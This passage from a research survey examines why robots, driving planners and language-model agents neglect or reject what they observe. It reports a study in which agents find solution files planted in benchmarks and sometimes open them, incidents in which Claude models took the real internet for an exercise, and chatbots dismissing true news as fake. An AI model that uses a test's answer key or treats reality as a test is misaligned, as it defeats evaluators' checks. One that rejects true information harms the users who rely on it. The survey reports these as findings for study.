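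The researchers then measured how well a separate program could predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were more predictable than the expert's. For the walker, the prediction error was less than a fifth as large for the imitator as for the expert. One walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement when it should have bent. Some imitators that should have run never started to move.

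Wen and colleagues also found that networks with two observations did better than networks with one in five of the six tasks, even though the extra observation made copying possible. To reduce copying, they trained the network to remove information about the previous action that did not help predict the next one. This raised the walker's average reward from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. The improvement was not significant when the networks worked from images.

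In another task, controlling a one-legged hopper, a simplified version of the remedy raised the reward from 293 to 683, even though it made the error in predicting unseen expert actions more than ten times larger. An engineer who chose between the two networks by their error on recordings would have picked the one that earned less reward.

### What newer robot research has changed

A shortage of data cannot fully explain why giving a network more history can hurt its performance. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained simulated robot arms on an endless stream of new demonstrations from a script that imitates human movement. Adding recent history to a network's input lowered its training error but could still make the robot less successful. The network may have copied its last action, or the longer input may have led it more often into situations unlike its training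 data, but Park and Levine do not claim to know which.

Robots can also do better when they look less often. In tests on two tasks, policies that took a new observation before every action failed almost completely, while policies that ran open loop for 25 actions at a time, without taking new observations, often succeeded. This may be because human demonstrators follow plans that can't be inferred from a single observation, so a robot that decides afresh at every step may keep switching between plans.

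Copying also depends on the type of network. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that older policies, which output a single best estimate of the action, still copied too much. Diffusion policies, a newer type that produces an action by gradually removing random noise, made too little use of the history they were given. The link between their successive actions was roughly 10 to 100 times weaker than in the experts' actions. Training them to reproduce their past actions as well as predict future ones tripled the success rate on average.

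Teaching a network exactly what to remember may not make it use its history properly. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a simulated robot that had to enter a seven-digit code and keep track of how many buttons it had pressed, and they trained the network to recover that number from its observations. The network became more accurate on unseen expert recordings, but in the robot's own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate from 56% to 19%.

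Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that expert recordings cover too few of the histories a robot creates through its own mistakes. They therefore gave the network only a few key moments, such as each button press, which look similar whether or not the robot fumbled in between. On four tasks with real robots, this method's success rate was 70% higher than that of the best alternative they tried.

### Driving without looking at the road

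Researchers often test learned driving systems by comparing their planned path with the path a human driver took in a recording. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) showed that this test can reveal little about whether a system uses its cameras. On nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, a planner could match the best published results using only the car's own motion. A car's current speed and direction are good predictors of where it will be in three seconds, unless something gets in its way.

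At least one planner with cameras, SparseDrive, does use what they detect. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it by removing one detected object at a time and measuring how far the planned path moved. Objects that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence, on average, as objects that could not. In some frames, however, removing the most influential irrelevant object moved the path as much as removing a relevant one.

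When Guo and colleagues suppressed the irrelevant objects, the standard scores changed by less than 0.1 metres. No one could have told from those scores whether the planner was reacting to the car ahead or to something beside the road.

Some developers now design the network to make this shortcut harder. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes a planner with a separate branch that plans from the surroundings, without access to the car's own motion while it processes the scene. Other developers add language models, hoping to interpret complicated scenes better. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) argues that standard driving scores cannot show whether any improvement comes from causal reasoning or from a new shortcut through language.

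*Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) provides some evidence of such a shortcut. It tested whether vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, could judge how fast the car carrying the camera was moving. A correct hint about the speed helped every model, and Qwen3-VL scored 82% when averaged over the speed categories. When the researchers replaced the hint with a wrong speed, the six models they tested this way performed below a chance baseline, so they would have done better by ignoring the hint and guessing. The models accepted the false hint and made little use of the images that contradicted it.

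The scene can still limit how much text affects an agent's actions. In tests of the driving model *GridDriver* (2026), instructions to make impossible turns shifted the planned path slightly sideways but left its length almost unchanged.

### Answering from expectation

A model can also rely on general knowledge instead of the image. Almost every dog in a photograph has four legs, so a vision-language model can correctly answer how many legs a dog has without counting them. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a test that distinguishes counting from relying on prior knowledge. It uses generated pictures of 91 well-known animals, 23 birds and 68 mammals, each with one extra leg. A model that answers from expectation would say that a five-legged dog has four legs.

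A wrong answer alone would not prove that the model relies on expectation, because it might be bad at counting or unable to make out the extra leg. The researchers produced each picture at three resolutions, 273 images in all, to check whether a sharper image helps. The type of mistake also matters, because a model that counts badly should err on both sides of the true number, while one that relies on expectation should keep giving the normal number for that animal.

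An even simpler test is to ask a model about an image without providing one. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models described the missing image anyway, often choosing details that would justify their answer. These descriptions were not noticeably different from descriptions of real images, so a reader cannot tell from a detailed description whether a model used the image.

Mentioning the test's name also raised the models' accuracy significantly. The researchers suggest that the models had learned patterns in the test from training data, including leaked questions. A model could therefore do well on a vision test partly because it recognises the test.

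*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the image. This is a crude swap test, because matching answers don't show that the model ignored the image. If a model says a dog has four legs both when it sees an ordinary dog and when it sees nothing, it may have counted the legs in the first case and guessed in the second. The researchers therefore treat the comparison as indirect evidence of what the model did when it had the image. A picture of a five-legged dog is a better test, because expectation and observation then lead to different answers.

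### Robots that ignore the instruction or the object

A vision-language-action model extends this kind of network to robots. It receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the bowl", and outputs movements. It can therefore ignore either the instruction or the images.

*LangForce* (2026) shows that some tests depend little on the instruction. The researchers trained one version of Qwen3VL-4B-GR00T with instructions and another that never received them. On 24 simulated tasks, the version with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the version without them 44.6%. The training and test scenes were so similar that a model could usually infer the task from the image. The version with instructions could therefore have ignored them and still done almost as well, though the result does not show that it did.

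Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm on which many models succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that models achieve these scores largely by memorising responses to the training scenes rather than by understanding the instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested models after changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table gives the success rates of OpenVLA, an openly available model, and OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant.

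| What the researchers changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Noise in the images | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Layout of the objects | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| Overall | 15.6% | 69.6% |

A robot that fails after a change may still be using its camera. If someone moves only the camera, a robot that ignores the image and replays a memorised movement will still succeed. OpenVLA almost always failed when the camera moved, so the image must have influenced its movements, although it interpreted the new view badly. Moving the objects is a better test for memorised movements, because the old movement then leads to the wrong place.

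Newer models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for its own model, 2.1 percentage points higher than π0.5, a model from the US company Physical Intelligence. But *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) found that π0.5 still relies on a shortcut. When researchers moved the object named in the instruction, the model's attention shifted to the new position, but the arm reached for the position the object had occupied in training.

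To find out why, the researchers blocked different connections inside the network. A direct route from the words of the instruction to the part that produces movements carried the memorised location. Another route, linking the instruction to the object in the image, pushed the arm towards the correct place. The direct route usually determined the movement. They propose strengthening the link to the image and weakening the memorised response.

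In Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6, a word could trigger a memorised movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the model on rearranged scenes with two possible targets, where guessing would be right half the time. The model always chose the correct target when the instruction gave a position, such as top or bottom, but did so in only 5% of cases when it gave a colour. A score that far below chance points to a consistent mistake. The word "red" triggered a learned downward movement wherever the red object was, so the model was using the instruction but not the colour information in the image.

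*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that π0.5 and a later GR00T model, N1.7, reacted strongly to an empty instruction and even more strongly to words about direction. Both reacted comparatively little to rewording or to the name of an object that was not there. A robot should ignore rewording that keeps the meaning the same, but it should not carry on as usual when someone asks for a missing object.

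### Is neglect a form of rejection?

These networks act as if they had rejected an observation, although they never judged it to be false. That difference affects what can be done about the problem. Agreement among several independent sensors may lead an agent to accept a reading it had doubted, but a network that has never learned to use its camera will not respond to a hundred more images of the same obstacle.

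The experiment with π0.5 also shows that a trained network that seems to neglect an input may be doing something closer to what this report calls discounting. The object's new position did influence the part of the network that produces movements, but a stronger influence overrode it. Engineers may therefore be able to fix the problem by changing the balance between the two influences, without teaching the network to recognise the object again.

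Ignoring an input can also be harmless, as long as the input stays redundant. *Less is More* (2025) describes a driving model that performed about as well without written instructions, because it could infer what to do from the scene and its training. Ignoring an observation becomes dangerous when it disagrees with the cue the network follows, which may be rare in both the training data and the test. If they disagree in 2% of test cases, a network that follows the cue and never uses the observation can still score 98%.

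A robustness test can also hide the fact that a model is ignoring its inputs. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a successor to the earlier robot tests, measures how much each model's score changes from its own score under normal conditions. If the test rewords a request without changing its meaning, a robot that ignores language will score the same as before and appear perfectly robust. To distinguish it from a robot that understood both versions, a tester has to keep the scene the same and ask for a different object.

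## Why do language-model agents overlook what they observe?

A robot that copies its last action may have learned almost nothing from its camera. A language-model agent can also act as if an observation were not there, even though the observation is text in the transcript it reads before every action.

The transcript contains earlier actions and observations, and often the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before acting. To write an action, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, the software picks one, and this repeats until the action is complete. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this calculation is a fixed function. The model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout the task, so an observation changes only the text that the model works on.

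Language models have no equivalent of a Kalman filter's gain, which an engineer can look up to see how much a reading counted. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that language-model agents lack a summary of the history that contains everything relevant to the next decision, and that no amount of reasoning over raw text can replace one. That may be too strong, because a model could work out an adequate summary internally each time it reads the transcript, though nothing in the design guarantees that it will.

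### Belief inertia

Wang and colleagues, whose agent went looking for a knife that was already in view, tried to find the moment at which such beliefs go wrong. They collected 100 cases from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, in which an agent's reasoning neglected what it had just observed. At three points in each case, they added a yes-or-no question to the transcript, such as whether the key was in the box, and compared the model's scores for the two answers:

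belief = [score(yes) − score(no)] with the transcript − [score(yes) − score(no)] without it

The subtraction removes any general tendency to answer yes to that question. The researchers then reversed the sign wherever the true answer was no, so a positive value always meant a correct belief.

Before the action, the average value was close to zero. After the agent chose its action but before it received the result, the value became strongly negative, so the agent had formed a confident, wrong belief. The observation then raised the value slightly but left it negative. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. It is closer to discounting than to neglect, because the observation changed the belief, but not enough.

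A long transcript was not the main cause, since 95% of the cases still showed the problem when the researchers kept only the last two turns. When the researchers added a correct description of the household's state, the agents' beliefs became correct and the agents succeeded more often, so they could act well on a correct belief. However, the description may have included facts missing from the observation, so the gain doesn't prove that the stale belief alone caused the failures.

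### When an agent treats its own action as evidence

The beliefs went wrong when the agent's own action was the only new text in the transcript. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how a model trained to predict an expert's behaviour can mislead itself in this way.

In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. A model that reads "the expert opens box 1" can therefore infer that the prize is in box 1. But if the model has to choose without information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random, reads its own choice in the transcript and infers in the same way, with certainty, that the prize is in whichever box it picked.

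This mistake can make a model resist a later observation. Suppose the expert was right 99% of the time. The agent chooses box 1, then gets a hint, from a source that is right 90% of the time, that the prize is in box 2. The odds that the prize is in box 1 are:

if its own choice counts as evidence: (0.99 / 0.01) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 11, or a probability of 92%

if its own choice does not count: 1 × (0.1 / 0.9) = 1/9, or a probability of 10%

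Ortega and colleagues propose solving this problem by treating the agent's actions as interventions, so that the agent learns only from their effects. The problem also disappears if the transcript contains everything the expert knew, because the expert's choices then add no new information.

The analysis is mathematical, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether it explains their cases. A simpler possibility is that an agent that has just issued a command to open a box expects, with good reason, that the box is now open. Ortega and colleagues' argument allows this expectation, because an action is evidence about its own effects, and the error is to treat the action as evidence about what was already true.

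### Estimate, verify, update

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to have the agent write down its beliefs in three stages before it acts. The agent first estimates what its last action should have done. It then compares this estimate with the observation and notes any mismatch. Finally, it updates a short description of the current state, which replaces much of the transcript at the next step.

The table gives some of the success rates on types of tasks that were not used to train the models. ScienceWorld is a text-based simulator of school science experiments.

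| Model | Test | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by imitation | ScienceWorld | 13.7% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning | ScienceWorld | 52.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning | ALFWorld | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, instructions only | ScienceWorld | 57.8% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, instructions only | ALFWorld | 47.6% | 49.8% |

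The largest gains came from very small models trained to use the method. DeepSeek V3.2 is far larger but only received instructions, so the results don't show whether its size or the lack of training explains its smaller gains. Extra reasoning alone did not account for the benefit. When told to reflect several times instead, DeepSeek wrote slightly more but succeeded on 46.3% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 49.8% with the method.

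The first step is also not quite a prediction, because in the researchers' formulas the model already has the new observation when it writes its estimate and could adjust the estimate to fit.

### Planted solutions

The agents in those cases overlooked something that contradicted their expectations. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how agents respond to useful information they were not looking for. The researchers planted complete solutions in three sets of tasks. They put a file named "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder for Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and SWE-bench Verified (software repair). For AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, they added a command to the help page with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

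The table shows how often three models (gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning) came across the solution and used it. Opening the file counted as use.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent came across it | Runs in which the agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the notice in 97.54% of runs but called the command in 0.53%. The Terminal-Bench figures are less striking than they look, because an agent could be counted as "coming across" a solution when it had only seen the file's name in a list.

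Giving an agent better tools made it less likely to use what it found. With only a command line, gpt-oss-120b used the planted file in 17.4% of its SWE-bench runs. Adding a file editor lowered this to 11.3%, although the agent completed more tasks. Engländer and colleagues suspect that a dedicated tool triggers a learned routine, so the agent starts editing before it has looked around.

More reasoning helped on some tasks. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of the solution from 11% to 37% on Terminal-Bench and from 0.8% to 17.4% on SWE-bench. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every setting.

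To study how training affects use of the planted solution, the researchers fine-tuned Command A Reasoning either on AppWorld tasks alone or on a broader range of command-line tasks. The narrowly trained version solved more AppWorld tasks on the first attempt, 44% against 35%. But over ten attempts, it used the planted solution at least once on only 27% of tasks, compared with 42% for the broadly trained version. Training on similar tasks does not always reduce use of the solution. On SWE-bench, a version trained on software repair used it more often than the version trained on command-line tasks, 21% against 15%.

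### Should an agent use an answer key?

Ignoring a planted solution could be proper conduct, just as a conscientious student who found the answers to an exam would not copy them. An agent that ignored the solution on principle would have understood what it observed.

Engländer and colleagues examined the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote after coming across a solution they did not use. They had GLM-4.7 classify this reasoning and checked 50 of the classifications by hand. The classifications included no case in which an agent suspected a trap. Depending on the model and the tasks, the agent stated a preference for its own approach in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases and never mentioned the solution in 50% to 99.6%. These results make deliberate refusal less likely but don't rule it out, since a model's written reasoning may omit what influenced it.

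The file names are better evidence on whether agents ignore solutions to avoid cheating. In one version of the Terminal-Bench experiment, the researchers put the solution in a file called "README.md", the usual name for a project's introductory notes. Avoiding cheating would give an agent no reason to leave such a file unopened. Yet gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly as often as the file labelled as a solution.

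A message prompting gpt-oss-120b to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant also raised its use of the solution, from 37% to 53%, and an instruction to find and run the file raised it to 95%. The agent was clearly able to use the file, but the instruction also gave it permission to do so, so the 95% result fits both explanations. A reminder can lose its effect during a long run, as happened in the 2026 incidents in which Claude models treated the real internet as part of an exercise.

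The experiments therefore distinguish finding a solution from using it, and inability from unwillingness or inattention. However, they cannot fully distinguish inattention from a reluctance to cheat that the agent does not state. A cleaner test would plant useful information that nobody could consider it cheating to use, such as a note that a program needed for the task had moved.

### Acting before the result arrives

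An agent can also miss information by not waiting for it. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) examined about 4,000 runs of software-repair agents and found three patterns. Some agents kept planning and did little. Others issued a series of dependent actions at once, as if each had already succeeded. Still others gave up or declared the task finished based on their own predictions. The second pattern is brief open-loop control, in which the agent has no observation to reject because it acts before one arrives.

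A language model scored each run from 0 to 10 on how strongly the agent preferred internal reasoning to interaction. Models built for extended reasoning averaged 3.5, and other models averaged 2.2. Higher scores were associated with fewer completed repairs, although an agent might also turn to planning because the task is already going badly.

Reasoning for longer was not itself the problem, since OpenAI's o1 scored 2.8 at low reasoning effort and 2.4 at high effort. This is consistent with the planted-solution results. When o1 could call tools through a built-in interface instead of writing commands as ordinary text, its score fell from 2.4 to 1.1 and it completed 47.7% of the repairs instead of 29.1%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer agents generally use such interfaces.

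### Stronger models

More capable models have not eliminated the problem. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports a swap test on agents that analyse biological data, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of 18 questions about gene activity in cells, Zhang and Li removed the evidence for the correct answer from one copy of the data and reversed it in another, so that it supported a different answer. They also shuffled the data while keeping the evidence intact, which changed the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

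The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. The agents answered correctly at first and also responded to both changes only 41% of the time.

The agents could reasonably keep an answer after the evidence for it was removed, because they had to choose from a list. One agent noticed that the gene it needed, PECAM1, was missing from the data and chose it anyway as "the only option left". Reversing the evidence is a stricter test, though a biologist might still suspect an error in data that contradict well-known biology. But in most of the runs where the agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict. They followed reversals that would not surprise a biologist only slightly more often, in 67% of runs.

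Prior knowledge seems to have been a large part of the cause. Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes. The agents then followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, so they had been able to read the evidence even when the names were visible. Their accuracy on the original data barely changed.

The agents had also often detected the mismatch. When asked whether the data supported their answer, they said it fully did in only 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer despite reversed evidence, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the reversed evidence. The model that could report a wall but still walked into it failed in a similar way.

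Other studies from 2026 also found agents that obtained information without using it:

- *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) tested whether six models changed their answers when a patient's details changed. Letting the models look up sections of the patient's record improved five of them. GPT-5.4 looked up the same sections as the others, but its score stayed at 5%. The best model reached only 27%.
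- In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents ran chemistry simulations that produced very long reports. When the software supplied a table of contents instead of the full text, the agents computed the correct value about as often but gave it as their answer less often.
- *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that agents gathered a result and carried on without incorporating it in 68% of runs. A language model made these classifications from the agents' transcripts, so they may miss changes of belief that an agent did not write down.

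Agents also make the opposite error and overreact to what they observe. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose a series of chemistry and biology experiments, and tracked how the models' beliefs changed as results came in. A rational agent cannot predict whether its next observation will raise or lower its estimate, because it would already have adjusted for any change it could foresee. The models' estimates tended to swing back, which indicates that they had moved too far. All five models overreacted, most of all to the first results.

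Differences between the tasks may explain the contrast. Akke and colleagues asked the models to choose experiments based on the results, and the models seldom knew the best choice in advance. Engländer and colleagues didn't tell their agents to expect a solution, and Zhang and Li's agents could answer most of the questions from memory. An agent may therefore give too much weight to results it has asked for and still overlook a fact that it wasn't looking for or thinks it already knows.

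## Why do language models dismiss true information as fake?

A language model gets facts from what it stored in its parameters during training and from the text it is reading. These can conflict because the world changes after training ends. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of the football World Cup. Argentina held the title from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, so a model trained before that match still has Argentina stored as the champions. When it reads a report of the final, it can change its answer or treat the report as a mistake or a hoax.

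The agents that analysed biological data often kept an answer from memory and did not mention that the data contradicted it. By contrast, a model that calls a true report fake has detected the conflict and found a reason to discount the report.

### Creating a conflict on purpose

To study such conflicts, researchers alter a document so that it contradicts an answer the model already has. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, did this by replacing the answer wherever it appeared. In a passage about the US declaring war on Germany in 1917, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", then asked whom the US fought in the First World War. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated:

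memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

When tested on passages altered to change the answer to a question, language models sometimes still gave the original answer. Models trained on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, did so up to 20% of the time, and models trained on questions about news stories up to 75%. Larger models gave the original answer more often, but training on altered passages brought the rate close to zero.

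However, swapping a name in a passage leaves clues that the text has been altered. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show an altered passage that makes London the capital of the US but still mentions the Washington Monument. They instead had ChatGPT write a complete, coherent passage supporting the false answer. When GPT-4 saw two such passages and nothing else, its memorisation ratio was only 8.9%. Some of the resistance seen in earlier tests was therefore probably a reasonable response to passages that made little sense.

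### What decides which source wins

The result changed when Xie and colleagues added passages that supported the stored answer. The table gives GPT-4's results on questions about people, films and similar subjects.

| Passages supporting the stored answer | Passages contradicting it | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 65.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 75.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 91.0% |

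Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Letting memory break a tie can be rational, because memory is evidence too. But GPT-4's memory was right on only 51% of these questions. In the basic version of the experiment, the model had also written the supporting passage from memory, so the passage added no independent evidence.

GPT-4 kept its stored answer more often for well-known subjects, about 80% of the time for the most popular ones. The order of the passages hardly affected GPT-4, but the much smaller Llama2-7B kept its stored answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 83% of the time when it came second.

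A model could score perfectly on a test made up only of false documents by ignoring every document. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) therefore included cases in which the document was right and the model wrong. Its 1,294 questions covered subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news. To create false documents, the researchers multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifted years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar, invented or absurd ones.

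Models were less likely to adopt an answer the further it was from their own, and less likely to give up an answer they had assigned a high probability. For example, when asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug used to treat agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 milligrams, but the correct answer was 30. It accepted a document that gave 30 and a false one that gave 45, a moderate overdose. It rejected false values of 3 and 300, which were proportionally much further from its own answer.

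The six models adopted the document's false answer in 31% to 63% of cases where only their own answer was right, and kept their own wrong answer in 4% to 7% of cases where only the document was right. In these conflicts, the models were much more likely to accept a false answer than to reject a true one, but which error is more common in practice also depends on how often documents are false.

### Newer models

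*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five more recent models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works. Each model read a one-sentence false statement, such as the name of the wrong director of a film, followed by the question. In a second version, the model first answered without the statement and then read it as a new source that disagreed. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the instructions warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

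| Model | Statement alone | After answering first: obscure subjects | After answering first: well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 94% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

The high figures overstate how readily the models abandoned correct answers. Without any document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer to abandon. DeepSeek's figures in the second version are low partly because some of its replies gave neither answer.

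A model may also follow a document without believing it, since it may reasonably take a sentence placed before a question as a premise the user wants it to accept. The last column supports this reading for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, which mostly stopped giving the false answer once the instructions changed.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect a model's answer as much as the facts it contains. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 openly available models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, and expanding the false statement into a coherent passage made every model more likely to accept it. In the most extreme case, rephrasing the question alone changed how often a model gave its stored answer by at least 80 percentage points. A single test is therefore weak evidence of how strongly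 a model favors its stored answers in general.

Facts that change over time, for which models most need recent documents, may be a particular problem. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents influenced models' answers least when facts were changing or disputed, and that whether a fact was changing or disputed predicted resistance better than its subject's popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no separate effect of how often people had edited a subject's Wikidata entry, but he used mostly stable facts, for which edits seldom reflect a change in the world.

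### Believing false documents without saying so

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) used only questions on health, psychology and economics that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time, then gave the models documents supporting a wrong answer. In multiple-choice tests, the models adopted the wrong answer in most cases. They did so less often on an older set of questions whose false claims were easier to spot.

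Only about a third of the answers across all the tests mentioned a conflict, and models that mentioned one were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Gemini and the two openly available models noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in their explanation to the user. A user who saw only the final answer would not know that the model had found a reason to doubt the document.

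In realistic writing tasks that included the false documents, Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes requests more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 did the task more often but also corrected the false claim at the highest rate. Both responses can protect the user, although a refusal is less useful if the document turns out to be right.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it insisted that the year was still 2024, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. When Karpathy told it that the date was 17 November 2025 and showed it news articles, images and search results, it accused him of trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes and described details in the images as supposed evidence.

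Karpathy then realised that he had not switched on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the news and confirmed several of the headlines he had shown it, including a delay to the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. It accepted the date and apologised for accusing him. Karpathy thought he had probably been using an earlier version with outdated instructions, so the released model may have behaved differently.

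The search tool returned the same kind of news the model had just dismissed, but this evidence did not depend on Karpathy's honesty.

As in Jaynes's argument about deception, the model's conclusion could follow from sound reasoning if its priors were wrong. Suppose it gave 2025 a probability of 1 in 1,000, and thought that 1 user in 100 would fake articles from the future. If it expected to see such articles in either case, the odds after reading them would be:

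P(trick) / P(2025) = (0.999 × 0.01) / 0.001 ≈ 10

It would then be about 91% sure of a trick. If it had instead given 2025 a 90% probability, it would have put the odds at 900 to 1 against a trick after reading the same articles.

The second prior is far more sensible. In a model's training data, 2024 may be the present, but nobody can use the model until its training is finished. If Gemini 3's data ended in December 2024, the model came out about 11 months later. With steady use over the following year, the average conversation would take place in May 2026, 17 months after the data ended. A prior that accounted for this delay would make unfamiliar news likely.

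A model's knowledge may be even more out of date than the end date of its training data suggests. People keep writing about events for years, so the data probably cover the last few months before that date more thinly than earlier periods.

### Treating the present as hypothetical

Other users reported that Gemini 3 doubted the date without arguing about it. One asked it to edit a newsletter about recent developments in AI. The instructions gave the date as 18 November 2025, but the summary of the model's reasoning showed that it treated that date as being in the future and the newsletter as fiction. It returned the edits without mentioning either assumption.

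In an online discussion in February 2026, another user asked who led the US Department of War. Gemini searched the web and correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it suspected that the news reports were satire or came from an alternate reality, partly because they mentioned a second Trump term. On other questions, it considered whether someone was testing how it handled invented scenarios. These individual reports don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that a model can still doubt true information after finding it through search.

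A swap test could miss this kind of rejection. If the search results had named someone else, Gemini would probably have given that name, so the results did influence its answer. But it treated them as the rules of a hypothetical exercise and kept its own view of the world. This makes little difference when a model is answering a factual question, but it matters more when an agent can act. Claude models in the 2026 incidents also took dates as signs of a simulation.

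Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every false statement in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, while its successor rejected genuine news. The two results are compatible. The wrong director for a film contradicts one stored fact, and accepting the error has little consequence. An article from an unexpected year contradicts the model's assumption about the current date, which affects how it interprets every other article. This explanation is a conjecture, since nobody ran both tests on the same model.

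### Denying breaking news

Early on 3 January 2026, the US carried out a large-scale strike on Venezuela and announced that it had captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro (Garcia Cano and Toropin, 2026). Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine WIRED asked four AI services why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. It used the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with Perplexity, which is built around web search.

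Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes chatbots' replies about the news. ChatGPT denied both the invasion and the capture, and suggested that sensational headlines and misinformation on social media had confused the user. Perplexity also denied the events, blamed misinformation or hypothetical scenarios, and said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

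Perplexity's phrase points to the mistake. Information that stops in late 2025 contains no report of a raid in January 2026, whether or not the raid took place:

P(no report | raid) = P(no report | no raid) = 1

The absence of a report was therefore no evidence against the raid. The user's question was weak evidence for it, because people ask about real events more often than invented ones. Such raids are rare, so a chatbot could reasonably have doubted the claim, but it had no grounds to deny it outright. It could have searched the web or said that its information might be out of date. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) notes that even chatbots that can search may not be designed for such questions.

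Four replies on one morning show that such denials happen, but not how often. Believing everything would not have been safe that day either. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes fake pictures of the real event. A chatbot that examined one of them could have correctly called the picture fake and then wrongly concluded that the capture was fake too. People make fake pictures of real events as well as invented ones, so a fake picture is weak evidence about whether the event happened.

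### Does resistance to manipulation cause disbelief?

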